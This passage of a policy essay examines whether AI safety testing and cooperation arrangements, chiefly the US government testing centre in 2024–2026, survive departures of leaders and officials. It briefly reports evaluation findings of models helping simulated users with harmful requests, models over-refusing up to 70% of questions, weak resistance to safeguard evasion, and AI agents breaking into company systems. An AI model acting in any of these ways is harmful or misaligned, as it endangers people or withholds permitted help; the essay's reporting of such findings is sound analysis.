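Newcomers also need to know what happened before they arrived. In the office example, a junior who cannot tell whether the senior did the task last year cannot follow the rule. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies games between organisations in which newcomers have not witnessed anything that happened before they joined, so memory and communication become part of the problem. This difficulty is severe in AI testing because of its secrecy and unwritten understandings.

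Laboratory experiments have so far given the theory little support. In the basic version of the game in Offerman, Potters and Verbon's *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (1998), players failed to take advantage of the overlap. In Xu and Potters' *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018), some two-member organisations replaced one member at a time, while others replaced both at once. Xu and Potters found "at best weak support" for the idea that overlap helps. Newcomers who overlapped with an existing member responded to the organisation's history, but this did not raise cooperation by much.

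In theory, overlap makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Everybody cheating is also a stable outcome in these games, and players who have never met may have no reason to expect cooperation. A real organisation may do better than the laboratory groups because it can train newcomers and tell them what their predecessors promised. But staggered departures alone are probably not enough.

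### What happens when countries change leaders

Governments allow a test outside the laboratory because the dates of leadership changes and many trade and treaty records are public. McGillivray and Smith (2004), in *The Impact of Leadership Turnover on Trading Relations Between States*, studied trade between pairs of countries. They compared countries where leaders need the support of many people to stay in power, such as democracies, with those where leaders need only a small group, such as autocracies.

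Trade stayed fairly constant in democracies whether or not the leader changed, while in autocracies it declined after a change of leader. But where trade had already fallen well below its historical level, which the study used as a sign of poor relations, a new leader in an autocracy tended to restore it. A change of leader in an autocracy thus appears to disrupt good relations and repair bad ones, which fits the idea that a new leader makes the past matter less.

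The second finding is more informative because, as McGillivray and Smith point out, several theories predict that democracies cooperate more, while theirs also predicts that a change of leader will weaken the influence of past behaviour. But trade can fall for reasons other than a quarrel between governments, and unusually low trade may recover anyway, so the finding supports their theory only to the extent that trade recovered more after a change of leader than without one. Autocrats also often lose power through coups or uprisings, which can disrupt trade whoever takes over.

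Military alliances are closer to an inherited promise, because one leader signs a commitment that later leaders have to keep. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between two countries from 1919 to 2001. They asked whether a country was more likely to break off an alliance before its scheduled end after a new leader came to power with support from different groups in society than the previous leader had.

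This separates a change of person from a change of interests, which is difficult to do in the AI cases. A later dataset by Leeds, Mattes and a colleague makes the same distinction. According to Mehrl's *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (2025), a leadership change counts in a democracy when the new leader comes from a different party, and in an autocracy when one ruling clique or regime replaces another. A king who succeeds his father doesn't count. About half of all leadership changes meet these criteria.

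Leeds and colleagues found that non-democracies were more likely to withdraw early from an alliance after such changes, but that democracies were, on average, no more likely to do so when a new party took office. This is an association, and it covers only formal alliances, which governments had usually negotiated with care and would find embarrassing to break.

In their 2006 manuscript *Premature Alliance Termination*, Leeds and Savun examined 304 alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Alliances were more likely to end early after a member's power or political system changed, after an outside threat receded, or after a member formed another alliance. Only 34% ended in a violation, and in 25% of cases the partners agreed to replace the alliance with a new one. An AI safety agreement that disappears may likewise have been renegotiated, so it makes sense to look for a replacement before calling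 the promise broken.

Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, found that democracies were steadier than non-democracies in their alliances, United Nations votes and economic sanctions. But both were more likely to change trade policy when a leader with different supporters took over. This seems to conflict with the 2004 finding that democracies' trade barely responds to new leaders. The two studies may differ because the earlier one looked at changes of leader in general, many of which keep the same party in power.

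Mehrl tested whether new leaders affected orders for major weapons from 1950 to 2022. The study included only suppliers that had received at least one order from the buyer in an earlier five-year period. It counted new orders because deliveries soon after a change of leader may fulfil old contracts. (Similarly, an AI testing report published after a departure may describe a test agreed before it.) Mehrl expected orders to fall but found no consistent effect, even in autocracies where one person held most of the power. A change of ruling coalition had a statistically significant effect in just one of the main models, where it lowered the probability of an order by only 1.5 percent.

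Mehrl suggests that exporters use weapons sales to gain influence, which gives them a reason to keep supplying a country after its leadership changes. Similarly, an AI developer that wants a new government to listen to it may have a reason to keep offering access to its models, even if the officials it dealt with have left.

Leeds and Mattes argue that democracies are steadier because their institutions for choosing leaders and making policy give new leaders less reason and less opportunity to change course. Britain and the United States have such institutions, but an agreement that rests on officials' goodwill may bypass many of them, since a new minister can let it lapse without a vote. An AI developer's chief executive may answer to a small board or a few large shareholders, so a company looks more like the countries where a change of leader mattered most, although nobody seems to have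 tested the comparison.

Even in democracies, the pattern may not last. In *New Rice book*, Rice University's announcement of the 2022 study, Leeds says that Brexit and some of President Trump's first-term foreign policy changes may be exceptions, but that it remains to be seen whether political polarisation and weakening democratic institutions will alter the pattern. The alliance data end in 2001, before Brexit and Trump's first term.

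## US government testing of AI models through changes of leadership, 2024 to 2026

The US testing centre is the closest thing in AI to a test of these ideas. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the US changed presidents and the centre lost three directors, one of them after four days in the job. In that time, the number of companies that had agreed to let the centre test their models rose from two to five. Meanwhile, the White House took more control of the centre, and the public saw less of what it found.

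### The directors

| Head | In post | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to early 2025 | Left within weeks of the change of president |
| Interim period | Early 2025 to April 2026 | |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | The government reversed its choice |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned, with no reason given |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still acting in November, while also running NIST |

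Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, worked at the centre from April 2024 to January 2025. In a March 2025 talk, *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, he said Kelly had come from the Biden White House to set up the team (Reich, 2025). She and a few others had left by then. Reich said that they, like him, had left by choice and not because the new administration had cut their jobs. But Kelly left soon after the new president took office, so it is hard to separate the effect of her exit from the effect of the change of government.

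More than a year later, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Accounts of what happened next differ. The Washington Post's sources, as quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), said Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Post reported that the White House did this after realising he had worked for Anthropic. The company was then in an open dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

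*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a milder account from the Commerce Department. An official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, and Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the hiring process at the time. The accounts differ on who made the decision and whether he had started the job, but in both, the government chose him and reversed that choice within days.

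Burns had no time to build relationships as director, so his removal is weak evidence of what happens when a champion leaves. But the centre did lose someone who already knew people at two of the companies it tests. UK AISI recruited people with similar industry backgrounds, including Jade Leung. If the Post is right, Burns's background disqualified him in Washington, which may put off other candidates from the industry.

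His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months. A Commerce official then told Axios that his appointment had always been meant to be temporary (*Scoop*, July 2026). But in April the department's spokesman had told Mitchell that Fall would be "the next Director", and the statement Mitchell quoted did not mention a limited term.

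The official also said that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. This weakly supports the claim that Fall's exit was planned. Raman had taken over NIST only on 30 June, about three weeks before the resignation became public, and may have begun the search then because Fall had recently given notice. The claim also helps the department because it makes an abrupt exit look orderly. The administration did not say why Fall left, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

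The departure would be more informative if it was planned, but either way the succession went badly. In July the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". Nearly sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent leader.

### What the companies kept doing

The centre signed its first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, under Kelly. Each was a memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written statement of what two parties intend to do together, which courts usually can't enforce. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the centre access to major new models before and after release, and do joint research with it on measuring and reducing risks. The centre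 would work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements.

In March 2025, after Kelly had gone, Reich said that to the best of his knowledge no company had withdrawn from voluntary testing and the vast majority of the staff were still there. He had left in January, so he knew about the weeks since then only from what he had heard. Better evidence came in September 2025, during the interim period. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that the centre had recently worked with both companies, and with UK AISI, to find security flaws in their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post describing specific improvements they had made as a result. This cooperation was substantive, because the companies changed their products in response to what the testers found, and it was reported at least six months after the director who had announced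 the agreements left.

The centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, twelve days after the Commerce Department named Fall as director. Three large companies are very unlikely to have negotiated agreements with the government from scratch in that time, so presumably much of the work was done before he arrived, when the centre had no permanent director. The public record doesn't show whether the technical staff, NIST's managers or the Commerce Secretary's office did that work.

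The centre also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to bring them into line with the Commerce Secretary's instructions and Trump's AI Action Plan. It did not say which terms had changed. New agreements replaced the old ones, as happened with many of the alliances that Leeds and Savun studied.

The Anthropic agreement was under the most strain. The defence secretary had declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and in April the White House had reportedly forced out a director for having worked there. Yet in May the government told Axios that the partnership was one of two that were "ongoing". If testing had depended on warm relations between leaders, this partnership should have been the first to end. However, "ongoing" was the government's own word, and an agreement can be ongoing while few models are submitted for testing.

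The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but NIST did not break that total down by company or by year. It therefore doesn't show whether the centre kept a steady pace from 2024 or started fast and then slowed. It also predates most of the later changes.

The May agreements brought more people into the work. They support testing in classified settings, and evaluators from across government may take part through a national security task force that the centre convenes, so a company may get to know officials in several agencies. But the centre is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government, so these links may all run through the same small office. They would then be more like several accounts at one advertising agency, which gave little protection in Rogan's study, than accounts at separate agencies that cooperate.

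### What weakened

The clearest loss was in public reporting. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to run a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the Journal's story, one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the White House's National Cyber Director. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. The centre was expected to keep testing internally.

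On 26 June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House, asking it to let the centre publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the centre had helped expose weaknesses in Chinese models. He addressed the letter to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The Commerce Secretary, whose department includes the centre, only received a copy, so Budd apparently thought the decision lay with the White House.

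The centre was still publishing evaluations in July, the month that Fall resigned. On 17 July it published NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which rated that Chinese model as probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) at its release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, came out the same month, so the US and British institutes were still working together.

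These reports seem to have been narrower than earlier ones. In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the Commerce Secretary that the centre no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate what they tell users (Khanna, 2026). The published record fits this complaint. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had listed censorship among the dangers of a Chinese company's models. The key findings on GLM-5.2 covered its general and cyber abilities and its safeguards, but not censorship. By November, according to the Associated Press, the centre had stopped publishing its research.

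The July reports are weak evidence that American companies were cooperating with the centre. The centre can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, so it could have kept publishing reports on Chinese models even if every American company had withdrawn. The end of the reports is also weak evidence that any American company withdrew.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. NDTV noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre.

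Money was short from the beginning, a weakness that no director's departure caused. Reich said Congress never authorised or funded the original institute, so the Commerce Department paid for it out of what was left in its budget. Reich himself cost the government nothing because Stanford had lent him, which he joked was one of his main qualifications. In November 2026 the centre's budget was still only about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Representative Jay Obernolte, who has sponsored a bill to give the centre a legal basis, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026).

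Staff losses are harder to assess. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many people had left or whether they included those who dealt with the companies. Reich had said twenty months earlier that most of the team had stayed.

The two name changes mattered less. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the centre's main role more or less unchanged, including its voluntary agreements with companies. The second change followed a September 2026 order for the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*,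 2026). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Because the order applied to every agency, the new name is no evidence of how the White House regards this one.

### The reporting line to the White House

In October 2026 the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' summary of the report, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), a White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed and Fall was appointed,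 so Fall may never have had full control of the centre.

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in practice, or a looser arrangement that came before it.

Critics fear that the White House could change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. This fear has some basis, since White House officials reportedly removed a director and stopped the centre's reports in 2026, but nobody has shown that they altered a test result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also objects to the wider trend of treating model safety as a matter of national security, which he thinks favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

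Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. This is also plausible. The centre, a small unit inside the Commerce Department, had been left out of Gold Eagle, and the June order gave other agencies work that overlapped with its own. Kratsios had also told lawmakers that the centre would benefit from more resources. It has not yet received more money, and the White House can't provide it alone because Congress controls the budget.

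Both readings could be true, since the centre could gain influence within the government while becoming less independent of it. The arrangement is fragile because it is informal. If it depends on what Kratsios, Cairncross and Lutnick have agreed among themselves, it may not last after they leave. Senior White House staff also tend to leave together when the president does, the kind of collective exit Rogan warned about.

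More people in the White House can now claim responsibility for the subject as well. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. A company with a concern about a test could now reasonably take it to the centre, Kratsios, Cairncross or Clayton. That gives the company other contacts if one of them leaves, but it may also mean that nobody is clearly responsible.

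### Departures or decisions

| Date | Event | Kind of event | What is known about testing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Kelly leaves | Departure, soon after a change of government | OpenAI and Anthropic keep working with the centre |
| June 2025 | First change of name | Policy | Main tasks and agreements continue |
| April 2026 | Burns removed | Departure imposed by a political decision | Three more companies sign within two weeks |
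| June 2026 | Executive order and pause on reports | Policy | Internal testing expected to continue |
| July 2026 | Fall resigns | Departure, reason unknown | No company is known to have withdrawn |
| Autumn 2026 | Second change of name, reporting to the White House | Policy | Too early to tell |

Khanna's letter raised the missing results together with the lack of a permanent director, and a press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP said the centre had stopped publishing them "in the absence of permanent leadership". But the Journal reported the pause six weeks before Fall's resignation became public, so his departure can't have caused it. The pause may even have contributed to his departure, if he left because others were taking over the centre's work. A strong permanent director might have got the decision reversed, but the centre had a director when the order came, and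 he either didn't try to stop it or didn't succeed.

So political decisions explain most of what weakened. They also help to explain what survived, because the new administration wanted the testing to continue. Reich thought the centre's focus on threats that worry both parties, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, also helped. As in Britain, policy on testing mostly survived the change of government. The case is weak evidence of what would happen under a government that wanted the testing to stop.

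The companies had their own reasons to continue. Reich argued that the original promises had been easy to negotiate because testing lets a company say that others check its work, and may protect it from liability if something goes wrong. He had not seen the negotiations, so this is an informed guess, but it fits OpenAI's public request in June 2026 for the centre to be strengthened. A company that merely tolerated testing would have had little reason to ask for that.

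Developers may also want officials to know their models well, even if testing is voluntary, because the government can block those models. In June 2026 it blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks over national security concerns. Lutnick lifted the ban after saying that the company had dealt with those concerns.

This interest could weaken even if nobody leaves. If the centre never publishes its findings, a company gains less by saying that outsiders have checked its work. The external auditors that companies promised to hire in September 2026 also let them say this without the centre's tests. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what role government testing would then have.

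The staff probably made the most difference during the interim period. In March 2025, most of the people who had run the tests and talked to the companies' engineers under Kelly were reportedly still there. This explanation has the least evidence for the later period, because there are no public figures on who stayed. The plan to move three senior officials could test it. If the companies' contacts are among them, testing may continue with the same people in a different building, and the centre may keep only its name and the agreements.

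The text of the agreements probably did less to hold the cooperation together. The companies had made them with the institute, not with Kelly, so nobody had to start again when she left, and her successors had something to renegotiate. But the agreements survived because both sides still wanted what was in them. Either side can withdraw from an MOU, and the government reopened these when its priorities changed.

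This case is evidence that this kind of testing can continue, and even expand, for more than a year without a permanent director. It does not show that champions are unimportant. Burns and Fall were gone too soon to become champions, and Kelly, who did have time, left around the same time as the government that appointed her.

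## Informal arrangements and how they end

The US testing centre has an office, staff and signed agreements. Much other AI cooperation has less formal structure. For example, two companies try something once, two governments agree to keep talking, or some executives sign a page of promises. Organisations often keep such arrangements informal on purpose, even though they can look unfinished.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, calls informal agreements the most common form of international cooperation and the least studied. They range from spoken deals to detailed executive agreements. A treaty makes a promise more credible because a state publicly stakes its reputation on keeping it. Governments that choose an informal deal give up some of that credibility, but they can make the deal quietly, and quickly because no legislature has to ratify it. They can also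 revise or drop it easily.

One of Lipson's examples is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which the United States and the Soviet Union settled informally. As part of the settlement, the Kennedy administration privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey and did so within months. The people who made the promise also kept it, so it never depended on a successor.

All four advantages matter in AI. New models appear every few months, and a company may tell a trusted tester about a flaw that it would not announce to customers. British officials could drop their request for model weights in 2023 without renegotiating a contract. A nervous company is also more willing to start something it can easily stop. The drawback is that nobody has to announce the end of an informal arrangement, so it often has no clear date, which makes it hard to judge whether somebody's departure contributed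 to it.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) thank four people for facilitating the exercise. Three were at OpenAI: D. Sculley, Kai Xiao and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders. The fourth, Marius Hobbhahn, was at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator.

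The companies exchanged fairly little. Each tested only models that the other already sold to the public, through the ordinary programming interface (API). Anthropic could not use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Each company relaxed some external safety filters that would have blocked the tests. They showed each other their results before publication to avoid misunderstandings.

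Even so, in this work each company published unflattering findings about a competitor and accepted some about itself. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, while OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for invented facts, and resisted some attempts to get round their safeguards less well than o3 did.

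The exercise was also awkward to do because Anthropic had built its tools for its own models. Two of OpenAI's models made clear errors when using the tools in about 6% of conversations. A second round would presumably have gone better, because the researchers now knew where the problems were. Broschak and Block describe this kind of relationship-specific knowledge, which is mostly wasted when an exercise is run only once.

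Zaremba and Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, hoped to test future models and cover more subjects, according to TechBriefly (2025). But in the post that announced the results, Bowman and colleagues wrote that they expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because of the logistics. They thought that publishing test materials for anyone to use would scale better. A company can also use published materials without a contact at the other company, so they remain useful whoever leaves.

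*Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Briefly's copy of a trade-press report, says that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access soon after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. Another account says that only one OpenAI team lost access, so the dispute may have had little to do with the tests.

The companies came close to a second round in 2026. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reports that this was before that summer's security incidents. According to 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the story, the agreement would have been legally binding, covered only models already on sale, and barred each side from keeping the other's data.

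Accounts of what happened next conflict. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* describes the talks as still under way in September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) says the deal fell through after reaching the contracts stage. The Information broke the story, and its word "neared" fits Ehsan's version better, but a stalled negotiation can look finished to outsiders and later resume. In the same month, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

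The 2025 exercise was voluntary and took place, so Ehsan goes too far in blaming a structural trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. The companies managed the informal version within a few months but, as far as is known, had not signed the binding one more than a year later. Perhaps a contract gave more people a chance to object, although nobody has published the reason for the delay.

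Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). The timing is suggestive, but Bowman and colleagues do not name him among the people who facilitated the exercise, and the talks had apparently neared a deal before he left. OpenAI had also just reorganised its safety teams, which could have slowed outside projects whether or not he stayed. It is not publicly clear whether all four facilitators kept their roles through 2026. The best evidence against blaming a departure is that Anthropic's researchers already expected little repetition when the people who had made the exercise work had only just finished it.

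### American and Chinese officials

Governments can let talks lapse just as quietly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at their 2023 summit. Officials from both countries then held a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

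The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. The change of government removed the American officials responsible and may well have lengthened the gap, but the gap began about eight months earlier, while both presidents were still in office. The dispute over American limits on chip exports to China is one plausible cause. Bucknall and colleagues note that those limits, which the United States designed to protect its lead, have affected cooperation on AI.

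In September 2026, after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a new dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Axios reported that the two sides were to hold their next exchange by November. The American government called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China, according to Reuters, called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The different names do little harm if officials meet. The choice of offices to run the channel matters more, because an official with an urgent warning needs to know whom to call even if last year's contact has left.

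The new talks began without Biden's officials. Xi was in office throughout, so his presence cannot explain both the gap and the restart. A change in interests is a more likely explanation. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and both governments had new reasons to worry. The case suggests that talks can stop while their sponsors are still in office and resume under somebody else. But it is only one case, and a better-run first dialogue might have survived the election.

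Researchers in the United States and China cooperated more steadily. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and has stayed ahead since. These projects are informal too, but there are many of them and they do not all depend on the same few people, so if one professor retires, the others can carry on. Governments also have less direct control over these projects than over official meetings.

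### Company promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models before release and to share information about risks. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, made similar promises that September, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

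On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed an accord with Trump. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check that those controls work, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and make an independent board committee responsible for getting problems fixed.

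| | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven, then eight more | Six |
| Main promises | Outside testing before release, sharing information about risks | Internal controls, an internal check, an external auditor, a board committee |
| Who oversees it | No dedicated body | Undecided when the companies signed |
| Penalty for breaking it | None | None |
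| Link to law | To last until regulation covered much the same issues | May later become law or regulation |

The accord does more to make promises last inside each company than to settle who monitors the companies from outside. A board committee and an audit team can outlast the executive who signed, but NDTV Profit notes that the text does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

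Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but named no members, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It was also unclear whether its decisions would have any force, as The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* noted. A few days later, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, whose announced task is to coordinate dealings with companies rather than check that they keep their promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

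In November 2026, after the accord, OpenAI announced agreements to give four outside evaluators access to some of its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's statement that this work supports its commitments under the accord. The accord may have helped, but OpenAI had other reasons to act. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already pledged such access about two weeks before the accord, and California had just sued the company over its safety record.

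The 2023 commitments have had longer to be tested by departures. Of the seven executives who represented the companies at the White House, at least three had left their jobs by early 2025: Adam Selipsky of Amazon's cloud business, Nick Clegg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection. Meta signed again in 2026 without Clegg. Amazon did not sign, and neither did Microsoft, even though its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting. Anthropic sent Dario Amodei both times, and OpenAI sent Greg Brockman. There are too few companies to establish a pattern, but whether a company signed again clearly did not depend only on whether its 2023 representative was still there.

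Inflection is the closest example of a commitment ending because a leader left. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI services to businesses. It stopped developing advanced models, so its promise to have them tested became mostly irrelevant. But Suleyman's exit was part of a deal that changed the whole company, so even a well-prepared successor could hardly have preserved the commitment.

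Most of these promises are also easier to sustain than a joint project, because each company can keep them on its own. If the person who cares about them leaves, nobody at another company is expecting to hear from that person, so outsiders may be slow to notice when the company stops keeping them.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

A collapse outside AI safety is better documented, and the order of events is clearer. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms, and Renée DiResta became its research manager. In 2020 the observatory joined the University of Washington and two other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about American elections. Election officials and others could report claims to the partnership. Its analysts investigated them and alerted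 platforms such as Facebook and Twitter, which decided for themselves what to do.

Critics accused the partnership of helping the government to censor lawful speech. Its researchers denied this.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2022 | Missouri and Louisiana sue the federal government over its contacts with platforms |
| November 2022 | The partnership covers its last election |
| April 2023 | The House Judiciary Committee subpoenas Stanford |
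| May 2023 | Two activists sue Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and others |
| July 2023 | A judge restricts federal agencies from working with the partnership to get lawful posts removed |
| September 2023 | An appeals court strikes out that restriction |
| November 2023 | Stamos steps down as director |
| June 2024 | DiResta leaves after Stanford does not renew her contract |

The technology newsletter Platformer reported in June 2024 that Stanford was dismantling the observatory and had spent millions of dollars on legal costs. Stanford denied that it was closing the observatory because of outside pressure, but acknowledged that its founding grants would soon run out. Later that month the Supreme Court threw out the states' case because they lacked standing to bring it. By then the partnership had no plans to cover the 2024 election.

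DiResta's departure was a result of the decline, since a university that won't renew a research manager's contract has already decided to do less of that work or can't pay for it. Stamos's departure is harder to interpret. He left after months of lawsuits and congressional demands, but he also took a senior post at a security company. His exit may have made it harder to raise money or defend the programme, but pressure on the partnership had been building for well over a year by then.

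Stamos and DiResta had been senior figures across the whole observatory, so if losing them had been the main problem, its other work should have suffered about as badly as the election work. Yet Stanford said that the observatory's research on child safety, its journal and its annual conference would continue under new leadership. Child safety had broader political support and was probably easier to fund, which again suggests that pressure and money mattered more than the departures.

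Kate Starbird, who helped lead the partnership from the University of Washington, stayed in her job. That was enough for her centre to keep studying election rumours in 2024, but the partnership between researchers, platforms and officials did not return, because the other participants now faced legal and political consequences for taking part.

These cases therefore offer no good evidence for the common claim that cooperation collapses when its champions move. None of them shows work stopping because a champion left while policy, money and interests stayed the same. The claim could still be true of arrangements too low-profile for outsiders to notice, and a departure could make a weakened arrangement easier to abandon. But informal cooperation is so easy to leave that other pressures may often end it before a champion leaves.

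## Contracts and memoranda of understanding

British officials and AI companies could settle their 2023 dispute over model weights without a written agreement because the people involved had been there from the start. An official who inherited the job a year later would have had only colleagues' memories and a phrase from an announcement to rely on. Writing an agreement down is the easiest protection against this, and governments and AI companies now often do it, usually in a memorandum of understanding (MOU).

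### What a text can carry across a departure

In Broschak and Block's account, someone who leaves takes away knowledge, authority and regular contact. A contract or memorandum can record part of the knowledge and attach the authority to a post. It can't replace the contact, but it can oblige the organisation to appoint a successor.

Suppose a testing institute and a developer want an agreement that survives staff changes. It would begin by stating its purpose, so that newcomers can deal with cases nobody foresaw. It would then specify which models the institute can access, how long before release, and with which safeguards switched off. As contacts, it would list posts rather than individuals, such as the developer's head of evaluations, each with a deputy. If a post fell vacant, the organisation would have to name a replacement within, say, ten working days, and the deputy would continue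 any test already under way.

Confidentiality terms have to bind people after they change jobs, and both organisations after the agreement ends. Otherwise the developer has a reason to cut access whenever a tester resigns. The agreement should also settle who owns the results and who may publish them, since a new manager may object to what the old one allowed. It also needs a duration, a notice period for leaving, and a process for disputes, such as taking them first to the two heads of testing and then to their superiors if they haven't been resolved within a week.

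An agreement that relies on posts can lose its contact when a company abolishes one. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in 2026, for example, which could have left an agreement that relied on the head of one team without a contact. Naming a fallback post that nearly every large company keeps, such as chief legal officer, would help. Much of the knowledge will still be lost when people leave, because contracts don't record details such as which engineer answers messages at weekends or how two people learned to work together.

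### When one side stops performing

The legal form of an agreement matters most when one side stops doing what it promised. Under an MOU, the other side can do little except complain, appeal to someone more senior or stop cooperating too.

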